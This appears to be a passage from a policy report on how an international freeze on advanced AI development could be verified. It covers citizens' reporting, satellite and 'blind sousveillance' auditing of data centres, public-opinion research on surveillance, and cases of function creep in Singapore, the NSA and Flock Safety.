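Leaks sometimes reveal information that satellites can't. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, discussed its computing infrastructure and training methods. Leaked statements can be mistaken or exaggerated, so the analysis compares Liang's claims with technical papers and supply-chain data.

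Baker and colleagues suggest that the public might also notice the effects of forbidden AI, such as a sudden run of scientific or military advances. But a government could delay these signs by using the AI only inside one organisation, for instance to do more AI research. They think open sources work best when inspectors can follow up with a visit.

### Citizens' reporting

People who live near a hidden data centre, deliver its equipment or install its wiring may notice things that satellites miss. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1946 that citizens help enforce nuclear agreements. Joseph Rotblat, who, like Szilard, had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed the idea after the Cold War and called it societal verification.

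Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, argued that technical inspections were good enough for reducing nuclear arsenals but not for abolishing them. A system 90% to 95% effective might be acceptable for other weapons, but a state that hid even a few nuclear bombs could blackmail everyone else. He therefore wanted a treaty to give citizens of every member state the legal right and civic duty to report violations to an international authority. Szilard had suggested a tax-free reward of $1 million, which the accused government would pay and get back if the information proved false. Rotblat was wary of rewards because they might encourage false reports.

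Rotblat's main evidence that people would report their own governments was a 1958 opinion poll in six countries. In each country, a decisive majority favored a duty to report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons, and at least half of respondents said they would report such attempts themselves. Overall, 84% of scientists and engineers were willing to, compared with 69% of other people. But the question was hypothetical, and all six countries were democracies.

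Rotblat expected a treaty to help in dictatorships by requiring their governments to accept monitoring offices where citizens could make reports. A government that refused to join would face sanctions and suspicion. That pressure depends on nearly every other country having joined, and a citizen would still have to reach the office without the secret police noticing.

A freeze on AI would fit Rotblat's scheme less well than a ban on nuclear weapons does. Making bombs in secret takes many specialists and complex facilities, and so does building a large data centre. But Rotblat also relied on the public's fear of nuclear war, and many people do not think superintelligence is possible or dangerous. Witnesses would also struggle to recognise a violation, because training and inference look alike from outside. Bansak (2012) reports that Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior American arms-control official,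 imagined citizens detecting treaty violations with sensors in their phones. Near a data centre, such sensors might pick up the noise of cooling fans, but they would not show what the calculations were for.

False reports would be another problem. A cheating government could flood the authority with them so that nobody believed the true ones. Rotblat proposed to ignore anonymous reports, investigate informants' motives and punish deliberate lies. These rules would reduce hoaxes but also frighten honest witnesses, who most need anonymity in countries where reporting is dangerous.

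Governments have not adopted the idea. During negotiations on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, supporters proposed a "Rotblat clause" to set up citizens' reporting and protect people who took part. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) reports that the negotiators did not agree to it, although the treaty's supporters were mostly states without nuclear weapons and had little to hide.

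### A world without privacy

A more radical proposal is to let everybody see everything. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Enlightened surveillance* (2013) suggested that total surveillance might be the only way to stop a lone individual from creating a dangerous AI. *Petapixel cameras won't exist soon* (March 2026), a LessWrong forum post, applies similar reasoning to a pause in AI development. It describes a world where individuals can watch governments, companies and one another. In the extreme case, everyone is on a public livestream all day.

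The author argues that American and Chinese intelligence agencies are not under full democratic control, so people need a way to find superintelligence projects without a government's help. Governments already have spies, military satellites, drones and secret ways into most computers, and they can keep private groups from using similar tools by closing the airspace to drones or shutting down a satellite company that breaks their rules. The author therefore considers a camera that could recognise faces from outside a country's borders, but concludes that nobody will build one within ten years.

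The main obstacle is the width of the lens or mirror. Light spreads slightly as it passes through an opening, so two points that are close together blur into one. A wider opening reduces the blur. The smallest diameter that can separate two points is

D ≈ 1.22 × λ × L / s,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, L is the distance to the target and s is the distance between the points. A commenter on the post put the detail needed to recognise a face at about 3 millimetres. For green light, with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, and a camera 2,500 kilometres away, the formula gives

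1.22 × (5.5 × 10^-7 m) × (2.5 × 10^6 m) / (0.003 m) ≈ 560 m.

Another commenter reached a similar figure of about 500 metres. The main mirror of the James Webb Space Telescope is 6.5 metres across.

| Task | Distance | Detail | Minimum width of lens or mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the fans on a cooling unit | 500 km | 30 cm | 1.1 m |
| Recognise a face from low orbit | 500 km | 3 mm | 110 m |
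| Meet the post's own target | 10,000 km | 10 cm | 67 m |
| Recognise a face from farther away | 2,500 km | 3 mm | 560 m |

Several smaller telescopes could in principle work together as one large mirror, but the satellites carrying them would have to hold their relative positions to within a wavelength of light. One commenter said that somebody could build superintelligence well before anyone built the cameras.

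Even a perfect camera in space would show only the roof of a data centre. Identifying the people who walked in might reveal that a well-known researcher worked there, but not what anyone inside was doing. To learn that, the public would need cameras inside, which a government could refuse to allow. If those cameras showed researchers' screens, anyone watching could copy any forbidden algorithm on them.

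### Blind sousveillance

Citizens could avoid that danger if they learned only whether a data centre was keeping the rules. This arrangement, in which the public watches the powerful but receives only a verdict, could be called blind sousveillance. The phrase has no established literature, and nobody has published a complete design. The closest work is on monitoring that protects privacy while remaining accountable. Garfinkel's *The future of surveillance* discusses this kind of monitoring, mainly for governments that watch citizens.

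In a simple version, an automated auditor would run on a sealed computer inside the data centre. It would examine records of the work there and send an hourly message saying either "no violation" or "something is wrong". The public would treat a missing, late or unreadable message, or any sign that somebody had blocked the auditor's view, as "something is wrong", so the operator would gain nothing by cutting the auditor's connection. Each message would carry a date and a digital signature so that nobody could replay an old one.

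This format can leak little secret information. A choice between two messages carries one bit of information, so a year of hourly verdicts carries at most 24 × 365 = 8,760 bits, about a third of what a one-page description of a training method needs. A rigged auditor sending such a description would also have to raise thousands of alarms, which would expose it.

The auditor's code, its rules and every verdict would be public. In an essay summarised by ChainCatcher, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that software and hardware should be open and, ideally, verifiable by users themselves. Otherwise people have to decide whether to trust whoever built a device. Under a freeze, that decision would be especially awkward if the builder were the government under suspicion.

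Neither the host government nor its rival could be trusted to build the auditor alone. Universities or civic groups from several countries could publish a design, order ten identical machines, take apart nine chosen at random and escort the tenth to the data centre. This would probably catch a single rigged machine, but if every machine had the same flaw hidden inside a chip, the groups might miss it in all nine.

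A safer system would adapt Cankaya's plan, in which several computers must all agree, and let a civic group choose one of them. However, a fault in any one computer could cause a false alarm.

**Who checks its inputs?** Even an honest auditor can approve false records, so somebody has to check that every cable passes through the network taps and that no second hall of chips is hidden behind a wall. Members of the public cannot walk freely around a secure site, but they could send delegates to watch technicians install and seal the equipment, much as party representatives watch officials seal ballot boxes. The host would want to vet the delegates, and could use the vetting to keep out the most critical ones.

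Satellite images could provide a partial check. If a government declared a 100-megawatt site and its cooling equipment suggested 200, the public would have reason to ask questions. An estimate of 140 would mean much less, because Epoch AI's estimates are often wrong by that factor, but the extra 40 megawatts could power about 28,000 H100s.

If the monitoring system reported that something was wrong, the cause might be secret training or a broken sensor. The public could not find out which without learning more than the system is supposed to reveal. Inspectors, probably employed by governments, would have to investigate. Citizens would at least know that an investigation was needed, and could demand an answer through courts, elections or protests where these are free.

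Frequent false alarms would soon make people stop caring. If 100 data centres each reported every hour, they would produce 876,000 verdicts a year. A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would cause more than two alarms a day, while one in a million would cause about one a year.

An agreement could automatically require a site to shut down after a bad verdict until inspectors found the cause. For a large site, satellite images could help the public check that the cooling fans had stopped. The rule would give the verdict some effect even if officials wanted to ignore it. But it would also make every false alarm expensive and let a saboteur close a rival's data centre by tampering with a sensor.

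### Objections to public watching

Amateur investigators can harm innocent people. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Snooping vs. privacy*, Brin cites the capture of the Boston Marathon bombers in 2013 as a success for privately owned cameras. But during the same search, Reddit and Twitter users wrongly named a missing student as a suspect, and his family received a lot of abuse. Rotblat wanted scientists' organisations to keep a register of colleagues and notice when somebody changed jobs or stopped publishing. An AI researcher might do either because of illness or a new baby, and if the register were public, the change could lead strangers to harass them. Sending reports to an investigating body instead of posting them online would reduce this risk, as would watching buildings rather than people.

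Openness can also help attackers. A detailed public map of generators, substations and cooling equipment would help saboteurs, and a list of where governments stored disused AI chips would help thieves. Much of this information is already public for the largest sites, and blind sousveillance would add little because it publishes verdicts rather than site layouts. Publishing the auditor's code is riskier, for the same reason that publishing a classifier is.

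Some people could watch far more than others. Al-Sayed and colleagues find that money and expertise for nuclear monitoring are concentrated in the United States and, to a lesser extent, Western Europe. Analysts there tend to study countries their own governments already distrust. Governments are also often the largest buyers of commercial satellite images, which gives them influence over the companies selling the images. In October 2001 the American government bought exclusive rights to the Ikonos satellite's images of Afghanistan, so journalists and aid groups could not buy them during the war.

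For AI, the imbalance is partly reversed. Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States, where many local governments put building and pollution permits online. Public monitoring would therefore be more likely to expose a secret American project than a Chinese one. That would be good for Americans who distrust their government, but the US government could object that a treaty relying on such monitoring punished it for being open.

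Finally, most people could not check the evidence themselves, because interpreting satellite photographs takes expertise. Epoch AI once put Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Specialists also disagree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI ranked an Amazon site in Indiana as the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

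An automated auditor would be even harder to assess, and most people would have to choose which experts to believe. Publishing the design would at least let experts who distrust the government, or one another, examine it and report what they find.

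## What makes people accept or reject monitoring?

A freeze meant to last for years would outlast the governments that signed it, so voters in democracies would have to keep supporting it. They would have to want AI slowed, accept the monitoring needed to enforce the freeze, and trust whoever did the monitoring. A person can hold any one of these views without the others. Polls provide fairly clear evidence of what people think about slowing AI, but much less evidence of what they think about monitoring.

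### What polls show about AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults by the polling centre AP-NORC in late September 2026. Of these adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right. Democrats were more worried than Republicans (76% to 54%). Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules.

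Many people who think AI is moving too fast might still object to the terms of a freeze, which would prevent the United States from extending its lead. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults by the research organisation RAND in spring 2025. Asked how important it was for the country to lead the world in AI, 72% gave at least six out of ten, and 37% gave ten.

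The RAND survey also asked how important it was that the most capable AI systems "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". 78% of respondents rated this at least six out of ten, and 48% rated it ten. But few people would oppose oversight by a "responsible" entity, and the question mentioned no drawbacks. The answers show general support for oversight, but not how people would react to a particular kind of inspection.

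The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used a tougher test, giving 1,202 American adults the arguments on both sides before asking for their opinion. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons convincing, including the argument that enemies might gain the upper hand. But 74% still favoured a treaty that banned the development of such weapons and created an international agency to enforce the ban, down from 81% in 2024. The treaty is close in form to a freeze with inspectors, but a ban on weapons that fire without human control would require nothing of people who use chatbots.

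Americans also seem comfortable with tracking chips. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,023 likely voters and found that 60% supported a bill that would make exporters add security checks to advanced AI chips and report signs of smuggling, while 15% opposed it (*Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*, 2026).

None of these surveys asked whether people would accept monitoring to enforce a halt, or whom they would trust to do it. RAND did ask who should "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, which is close to asking whom people trust. The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret this as having no opinion, but it could also mean that respondents distrusted every option on the list. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said they could trust neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted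 the Republicans more.

In the RAND survey, more than half of the people who chose an institution picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. The odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23% higher for each extra point people gave to the importance of monitoring. The odds of choosing the American government were about 14% higher for each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI. An inspectorate run jointly by the United States and China would divide these groups, because some people would see it as international cooperation and others as giving a rival control.

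For more specific answers, the best available guide is research on other kinds of surveillance. That research covers counterterrorism, street cameras and the tracking of viruses, so its lessons apply to AI only by analogy.

### What the monitoring is for and whom it targets

*Understanding public acceptance of data collection by intelligence services in the Netherlands* (Oomens, van Wegberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 1,423 Dutch adults each rated short descriptions of six imaginary operations by the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable). The descriptions varied in the threat, the people affected, the method, the type of data, how long the collection lasted and what the service kept, so the researchers could estimate how much each detail affected the ratings.

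| Change in the description | Effect on the 7-point rating |
|---|---|
| Attack on the electricity network instead of terrorism | −0.44 |
| Theft of trade secrets instead of terrorism | −0.72 |
| Disinformation instead of terrorism | −0.77 |
| Data from thousands of Dutch residents instead of a few | −0.36 |
| Keeping all the data instead of only what is useful | −0.33 |
| Hacking a device instead of getting data from a foreign service | −0.16 |
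| Systematic collection instead of a single occasion | −0.08 |

The average acceptability rating was 5.2. Even a description that combined all the least popular details would get about 4.4, just on the acceptable side of neutral. The purpose of the monitoring mattered most. Changing it from terrorism to disinformation lowered the rating by 0.77 points, while extending the collection from a few residents to thousands and keeping all the data lowered it by 0.69.

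If the same pattern holds for AI monitoring, support would depend heavily on whether people believe in the danger. People who expect superintelligence to kill people might judge the monitoring as Dutch respondents judged surveillance for counterterrorism, while those who consider the danger remote or speculative might see it more like the monitoring of disinformation, the least popular purpose. Oomens and colleagues cite other research in which cyberattacks raised support for surveillance only when they caused deaths.

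The Dutch ratings are probably higher than they would be in many other countries. Trust in institutions is relatively high in the Netherlands, and the sample overrepresented older people, who were more accepting. Respondents also read, in a short description of the AIVD, that regulators oversee it. The interior ministry, which is responsible for the AIVD, helped pay for the research. These facts cast more doubt on the average rating than on the differences between descriptions.

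A larger set of experiments in 2019 found similar differences in Germany, Britain, France and Spain. Respondents read about a proposed surveillance law that would combine data from communications, video cameras and facial recognition. Some were told that the law would affect only potential criminals, some that it would affect everybody, and the rest were told nothing about its scope. Overall, 54% to 60% of respondents in each country supported it.

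Limiting the law to potential criminals raised support by 0.21 to 0.36 standard deviations, depending on the country. If the answers follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.36 would move a person from the middle of the population to above about 64% of it. Saying that the law would cover everybody made almost no difference compared with saying nothing about its scope. People apparently assume that surveillance covers everyone unless told otherwise, so a government that planned to inspect only data centres would have to say so clearly.

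Reminding people of recent terrorist attacks raised their support for surveillance laws by 0.26 to 0.48 standard deviations. The effect was similar whether the law covered everyone or only potential criminals. A disaster caused by AI might likewise raise public support for monitoring, whether careful or crude.

Support fell by 0.19 to 0.37 standard deviations when respondents read that independent experts had found the stored data to be "by no means secure" against theft. Limiting the law to potential criminals had raised support by about the same amount. An AI treaty would probably lead to similar news about security, because researchers regularly find new ways to attack the protected chips that some blind verification would use.

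### Who operates it

People may not think of surveillance as trading privacy for security, although politicians often assume they do. *Public Assessment of New Surveillance-Oriented Security Technologies* (Pavone and Degli Esposti, 2012) used discussion groups and questionnaires from six European countries. People who trusted political institutions thought the technologies made them safer and did not feel that they lost privacy. People who worried about the government's intentions saw a loss of privacy and no gain in safety.

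This would make it harder to win support for a compromise. A government could offer doubters more security in return for less privacy, but they would not believe the monitoring would make them safer.

In *Between security and convenience*, Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021) compared attitudes to facial recognition in China, Germany, Britain and the United States. They surveyed 6,633 people in 2019 and analysed the answers of the 6,099 who had already heard of the technology. In China 67% accepted it in general, compared with 50% in Britain, 48% in the United States and 38% in Germany. The answers changed considerably when the question named an operator.

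| Operator | China | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central government | 60% | 37% | 47% | 35% |
| Private companies | 17% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Public-private partnership | 53% | 58% | 51% | 48% |

In Germany, acceptance was almost four times as high for a partnership as for private companies. In China, Germany and Britain, acceptance differed by 31 to 43 percentage points between the most and least accepted operators. For any one operator, it differed by at most 25 points between countries. Americans distinguished less between operators.

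The popularity of partnerships matches the RAND survey's results, but it may partly reflect how pleasant the word sounds. Kostka and colleagues point out that almost all state surveillance technology already involves a private company. Their survey also recruited through phone apps and websites, and some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise the authorities.

Other evidence suggests that Chinese support is less solid than it looks. In two survey experiments with more than 2,000 respondents, people who learned that an authoritarian state intended to use digital surveillance to monitor the whole population and repress particular people became less supportive of it, especially of the more intrusive measures. *Authoritarian surveillance and public support for digital governance solutions* (Karpa and Rochlitz, 2024) found that awareness of possible government misuse also lowered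 support for digital government services in Russia, Turkey, Germany, Estonia and the United States. People who relied on government-controlled media were more supportive.

Appeals to security may backfire under authoritarian governments. An analysis of the International Social Survey Programme, which asks the same questions in many countries, found that a security justification strongly increased support for surveillance in liberal democracies but reduced it in rather autocratic countries. A US-China agreement would therefore need a different public justification in each country, although Beijing would depend less on public support.

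Party loyalty could also matter. In another experiment, people's views of surveillance after terrorist attacks depended on whether they liked the party that proposed it. Monitoring introduced by one American president could lose half its supporters under the next, even if the equipment stayed the same.

### Does it seem to work?

In the Dutch experiment, trust in the AIVD's competence strongly affected how people rated its operations. Each extra point of agreement, on a five-point scale, that the service was good at its job raised the rating of an operation by 0.38 points. Somebody who strongly agreed would rate the same operation about 1.1 points higher than somebody who disagreed, a bigger difference than any single detail of the operation could make.

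Neither trust that the service obeyed its rules nor trust in its supervision had a clear effect of its own. Oomens and colleagues suggest that people can believe a service follows the rules and still dislike those rules. The results don't show that a government can neglect supervision, because the different kinds of trust were closely related and the researchers never asked people to compare a supervised operation with an unsupervised one.

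Other studies also find that effectiveness matters. In a German experiment, it was the most important predictor of support for surveillance against terrorism. *A roadmap for developing acceptable surveillance based security measures*, using data from nine European countries, concludes that people may accept surveillance if they consider it accurate and effective, see that it targets criminals, and trust its operators. In all four of Kostka's countries, people who thought facial recognition more reliable than other ways of identifying someone had about twice the odds of accepting it. The direction of cause is uncertain here, because people who already like a technology may be more willing to believe it works.

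Inspectors enforcing a halt would have trouble showing that their monitoring worked. The police can point to an attack they prevented, but inspectors who found no secret training might have deterred everyone or missed a covert project. Publishing tests in which a friendly team tried to cheat would help, since people could see how often the inspectors caught the team. Failed tests would reduce confidence, but hiding them would reduce it further if they leaked.

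### Time limits and consent

Time limits, which politicians often attach to unpopular powers, hardly mattered in the Dutch experiment. Collecting data for three months scored 0.07 points below collecting it once, and systematic collection scored 0.08 below. People cared much more about what the service kept. A promise to delete irrelevant data therefore looks more persuasive than a promise to stop collecting data after a few months, though the experiment did not test a system meant to last for decades, which might provoke a stronger reaction.

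Many people also want a choice about being monitored. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019), nearly half of the British public thought they should be able to consent to facial recognition or opt out of it. Kostka and colleagues cite a survey of 6,100 Chinese citizens in which 83% wanted more control over their data and 75% would have liked the option of traditional identification.

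A freeze could not offer individuals this choice. If researchers or data centres could opt out, the ones that planned to cheat would do so. Ordinary users could opt out only by giving up AI. The public would therefore have to consent collectively, through elections and legislatures, and some of the people being monitored would have voted against it.

### The lesson of contact-tracing apps

People have rarely had to choose between a surveillance system that protects privacy by design and one that does not. *Public Opinion on Government Surveillance of Smartphones*, the outline of a German experiment planned for 2025, describes the effect of technical and legal design as understudied. The closest test came in 2020, when governments asked people to install apps that warned them if they had been near someone with COVID-19.

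In most versions, phones regularly broadcast random codes over short distances and recorded the codes they received from other phones. The versions differed in what happened after a positive test:

- In a centralised system, the infected person's phone sent a government server the codes it had received. The server worked out whose phones they came from and warned the owners, so the authorities could learn who had met whom.
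- In a decentralised system, the infected person's phone published only the codes it had broadcast. Every other phone downloaded the list and checked for matches itself, so the authorities never received a record of meetings.

The decentralised design resembles blind verification because it delivers a warning without revealing the data behind it. Baobao Zhang and colleagues tested its appeal in *Americans' Perceptions of Privacy and Surveillance in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). They showed about 2,000 American adults imaginary apps, randomly varied six features and asked how likely people were to download each one. Only decentralised storage had a statistically significant effect, making people more willing to download an app.

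But only 42% of respondents wanted the government to encourage everyone to use a contact-tracing app, while 57% supported expanding traditional contact tracing, in which a health worker asks an infected person for the names of everyone they have met. That method reveals much more to the authorities than a decentralised app does. People may have found it more familiar, or expected it to work better.

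In *Citizens' Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps* (2022), Laszlo Horvath, Susan Banducci and Oliver James asked British respondents to choose between versions of an app. Respondents preferred a centralised system run by the National Health Service (NHS) to a decentralised one. Reminding some of them about data breaches made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that trust in the NHS reduced people's worries about privacy.

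The system's design therefore seems to have mattered more than its operator in the American experiment, and less in the British one. The two results are compatible if people rely on technical safeguards when they have no institution they trust. But the British experiment combined central storage with a popular operator, so it cannot show how people would feel about central storage by an unpopular one. Both experiments also measured only what people said they would do.

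Downloads of Covid contact-tracing apps offer some evidence that people prefer more private designs, but they are hard to interpret. Germany abandoned plans for a centralised app and released a decentralised one in June 2020, which was downloaded about 18 million times in its first hundred days. France released a centralised app the same month and had fewer than three million downloads after four months. However, a relaunched French app, still centralised, eventually had tens of millions of downloads, partly because it could store the health pass people needed to enter restaurants. Many people accepted the less private design once it was useful to them.

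A freeze would offer fewer such rewards, because inspecting data centres does not give people access to places like restaurants. The benefit would be avoiding a disaster that many people do not expect.

### Can people understand a technical guarantee?

Blind verification will reassure the public only if people understand what it protects and believe that it works. Some people remain unconvinced even by a guarantee simple enough to test with a coin.

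Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people have taken illegal drugs. Each person secretly flips a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. A "yes" proves nothing about any individual, because the coin may have produced it. If a share p of the group has taken drugs, the expected share of "yes" answers is

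p/2 + 1/4.

If 40% say "yes", the researcher can calculate that p is about 30%. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues, 2005) reviewed decades of research on such methods and found that people answered somewhat more honestly than when an interviewer asked them directly. But in studies that could check answers against records, more than a third of those with something to admit still denied it. Some may have misunderstood the instructions, and others probably did not trust them.

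Differential privacy extends the same idea to large databases. It adds carefully chosen random noise so that the published results are almost the same with or without any one person's data. Companies such as Apple and Google use it, as did the 2020 American census.

Rachel Cummings, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Elissa Redmiles surveyed 2,424 people about differential privacy in *"I Need a Better Description"* (2021). People cared about the kinds of leak that differential privacy prevents, and were more willing to share information when those leaks were less likely. But the descriptions organisations use gave them haphazard and sometimes misleading expectations. For example, a description could make people expect protection from their own government when the system protected them only from outsiders.

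Better explanations of privacy protections can make people more willing to share data. *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020), by Aiping Xiong and colleagues, compared several descriptions of differential privacy in experiments about a health app. Participants understood more when the text explained what the technique meant for them than when it explained how the technique worked. When told what it meant for them, they were also more willing to share data under the version that adds noise before the data leaves a person's phone, which gives stronger protection than adding it later.

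An explanation of AI monitoring could follow the same approach. A lecture on hashes and network taps would probably reassure few people. It would be more useful to tell them how likely it is that anyone will check their conversations, and what happens if someone does. In Cankaya's design, 5,000 random checks a day would cover one request in 3.4 million. For somebody who makes 3,000 requests a year, the chance that the system would check even one of them is

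3,000 / 3,400,000 ≈ 0.09%,

or about one in 1,100. The explanation would have to add that a computer in a sealed room would read the chosen request, and that it should release only a verdict. Saying that nobody can ever see users' messages would be simpler but false, and people who discovered this might stop believing the rest.

A clear explanation also cannot make up for a government's poor record. Someone who thinks officials will secretly change the monitoring software has little reason to care how well the approved version protects them.

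### Data centres, researchers and private chats

This research suggests that the public would react very differently to the various kinds of monitoring in a freeze, though none of the studies tested this.

Inspecting a few hundred data centres has most of the features that make people accept monitoring. It targets a small number of rich companies, and with blind verification the inspectors would keep little data. Many Americans already dislike data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that 61% opposed having one built locally, up 12 percentage points in four months, and that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), opposition to a local data centre fell from 57% to 38% when the project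 came with AI safety rules. Neither poll asked about foreign inspectors, who would probably be less welcome than domestic ones.

Monitoring everyone's conversations with AI has most of the features that make people reject surveillance. It covers the whole population, and the material can be embarrassing. *A roadmap for developing acceptable surveillance based security measures* warns that people are likely to oppose a measure that could reveal sensitive information and leave them feeling exposed. Reading someone's conversation about their marriage or illness is more likely to do this than photographing them in a railway station.

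The Dutch results may understate how strongly people would object to chatbot monitoring. Respondents who worried about other people's privacy gave lower ratings, but worry about their own privacy had no clear effect. Oomens and colleagues suggest that most respondents did not imagine the AIVD would collect their data. Users of a monitored chatbot, however, would know that the system could check their data.

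The public might still accept monitoring. In the four-country experiment, support for the sweeping law was above 50% in every country, and people already share their conversations with AI companies. Many who would reject a permanent archive might accept random sampling with immediate deletion. Pollsters could test this fairly cheaply by describing the two systems to different groups, varying who runs them, and asking every group the same question.

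The public might accept the monitoring of AI researchers too easily. There are perhaps tens of thousands of these researchers, most voters have never met one, and the experiments show that people prefer surveillance of a few suspects to surveillance of everybody. A majority could therefore support interviews, searches and intercepted messages that it would never tolerate for itself. Public support would make these measures easier to introduce, but it would not make them fair to the researchers.

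Support might also fade if the freeze succeeded. Without a disaster, people could come to see the danger as imaginary and the inspectors as a waste of money. The people the freeze had protected would have no way of knowing that it had, while those who wanted stronger AI for medicine or economic growth could point to what they had lost.

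## What would keep the monitoring to its purpose?

Surveys can measure whether people trust an inspectorate, but not whether it deserves their trust. In *What we don't understand about trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) calls having more trust "a stupid aim". She argues that sensible people want to trust those who deserve it and distrust those who don't, so they have to judge whether somebody is competent, honest and reliable. Anyone who wants to be trusted should offer evidence that people can check and accept some risk in case of failure, as a shop does when it lets customers return what they bought.

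By this standard, AI inspectors would have to show that they used their access only to enforce the freeze, and they would have to lose something if they used it for anything else. A campaign to build confidence in them would have the wrong goal. Monitoring systems often fail to meet the standard because of function creep, in which officials use a system for purposes other than the one that justified it.

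### Three cases of function creep

Singapore launched TraceTogether, its contact-tracing app for COVID-19, in March 2020. That June the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, promised that the government would use the data "purely for contact tracing. Period" (quoted in Vulcan Post, 2021). The promise failed because the Criminal Procedure Code already let police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, with no exception for the app. Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, told Parliament that he had not thought of the code when he made the promise.

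According to Mothership (2021), Balakrishnan did not know that police could use the data until a member of the public asked him in late October 2020 whether he was certain they would not use it in murder cases. He asked his staff, who told him that the Criminal Procedure Code applied and that police had already requested the data once. The public learned this only in January 2021, when 78% of residents were taking part. The government's *Factsheet* (2020) on the programme carries a note that officials updated it the day after Balakrishnan's statement to Parliament, so it no longer shows exactly what they first told users.

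Public anger led to a new law within a month. *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, explains that the law limited police use to seven categories of serious crime, overrode any other law that allowed wider use, and made misuse by officials punishable with up to two years in prison. The government seems to have kept this narrower promise. Shanmugam (2022), in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*, said police had requested the data only once, for a murder in May 2020. *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) announced that the ministry had deleted everything except the data from that case, which police will keep indefinitely.

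The new law corrected the false promise partly by legalising what the minister had ruled out. The app's design did more than the law to limit the harm, because the app recorded no locations and erased each contact after 25 days. Police who asked after that would usually have found nothing. A freeze could repeat Singapore's mistake, because a treaty that restricts how inspectors use records would not automatically stop a prosecutor or tax office in a member country from demanding them.

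The American telephone records programme had a legal limit, but a secret court interpreted it so broadly that it had little effect. Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the government demand business records relevant to an authorised investigation. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted that the complete call records of large phone companies were relevant, because any of them might later help to trace a terrorist. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. In March 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied "No, sir", then added "not wittingly". In June newspapers published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden had leaked.

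NSA analysts were supposed to search the records only for phone numbers they had specific reasons to link to terrorism. In 2009 the agency admitted to the court that it had been checking incoming records against an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. For about six months the court made the agency get approval for nearly every search, but the collection continued and the public still didn't know about it.

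In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the bulk collection of phone records. Congress ended bulk collection that June. The phone companies kept the records and had to give the NSA only those connected to approved targets. This narrower system also failed. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of records because companies had sent it some that it had no right to receive, and the legal power lapsed in 2020.

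Judges and members of Congress had known about bulk collection for years, but it ended only after a leak. Future systems might have fewer potential leakers because, as Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* points out, AI now does work that once required human analysts.

American police use of licence-plate cameras shows how local agencies can lose control over who searches their data. Flock Safety's cameras record every passing vehicle, and thousands of police agencies can search one another's data. Flock's chief executive said each customer decided whom to share with. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a report by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, compared this claim with search logs from Washington State, where the law bars police from using local resources for civil immigration enforcement. It found that between May and August 2025, the US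 Border Patrol searched the data of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorised it. In the same period, a Texas officer searched cameras across the country, including some in Washington, and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". In its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025), Flock Safety said the university's report contains many errors.

Illinois passed a law in 2023 against sharing such data to enforce immigration or abortion laws. A state audit concluded that Flock had broken it by giving federal border officers access. Adams (2025), in *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law*, notes that the law set no specific penalty. Flock disputed the audit's legal conclusion but admitted that it had not created separate permissions for federal users, and it paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies.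 The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) describes another California city where a statewide search feature had been silently active on 29 of 30 cameras since they were installed. More than 250 agencies used it for about 600,000 unauthorised searches. In February 2026 the police chief shut the cameras down, and the council cancelled the contract.

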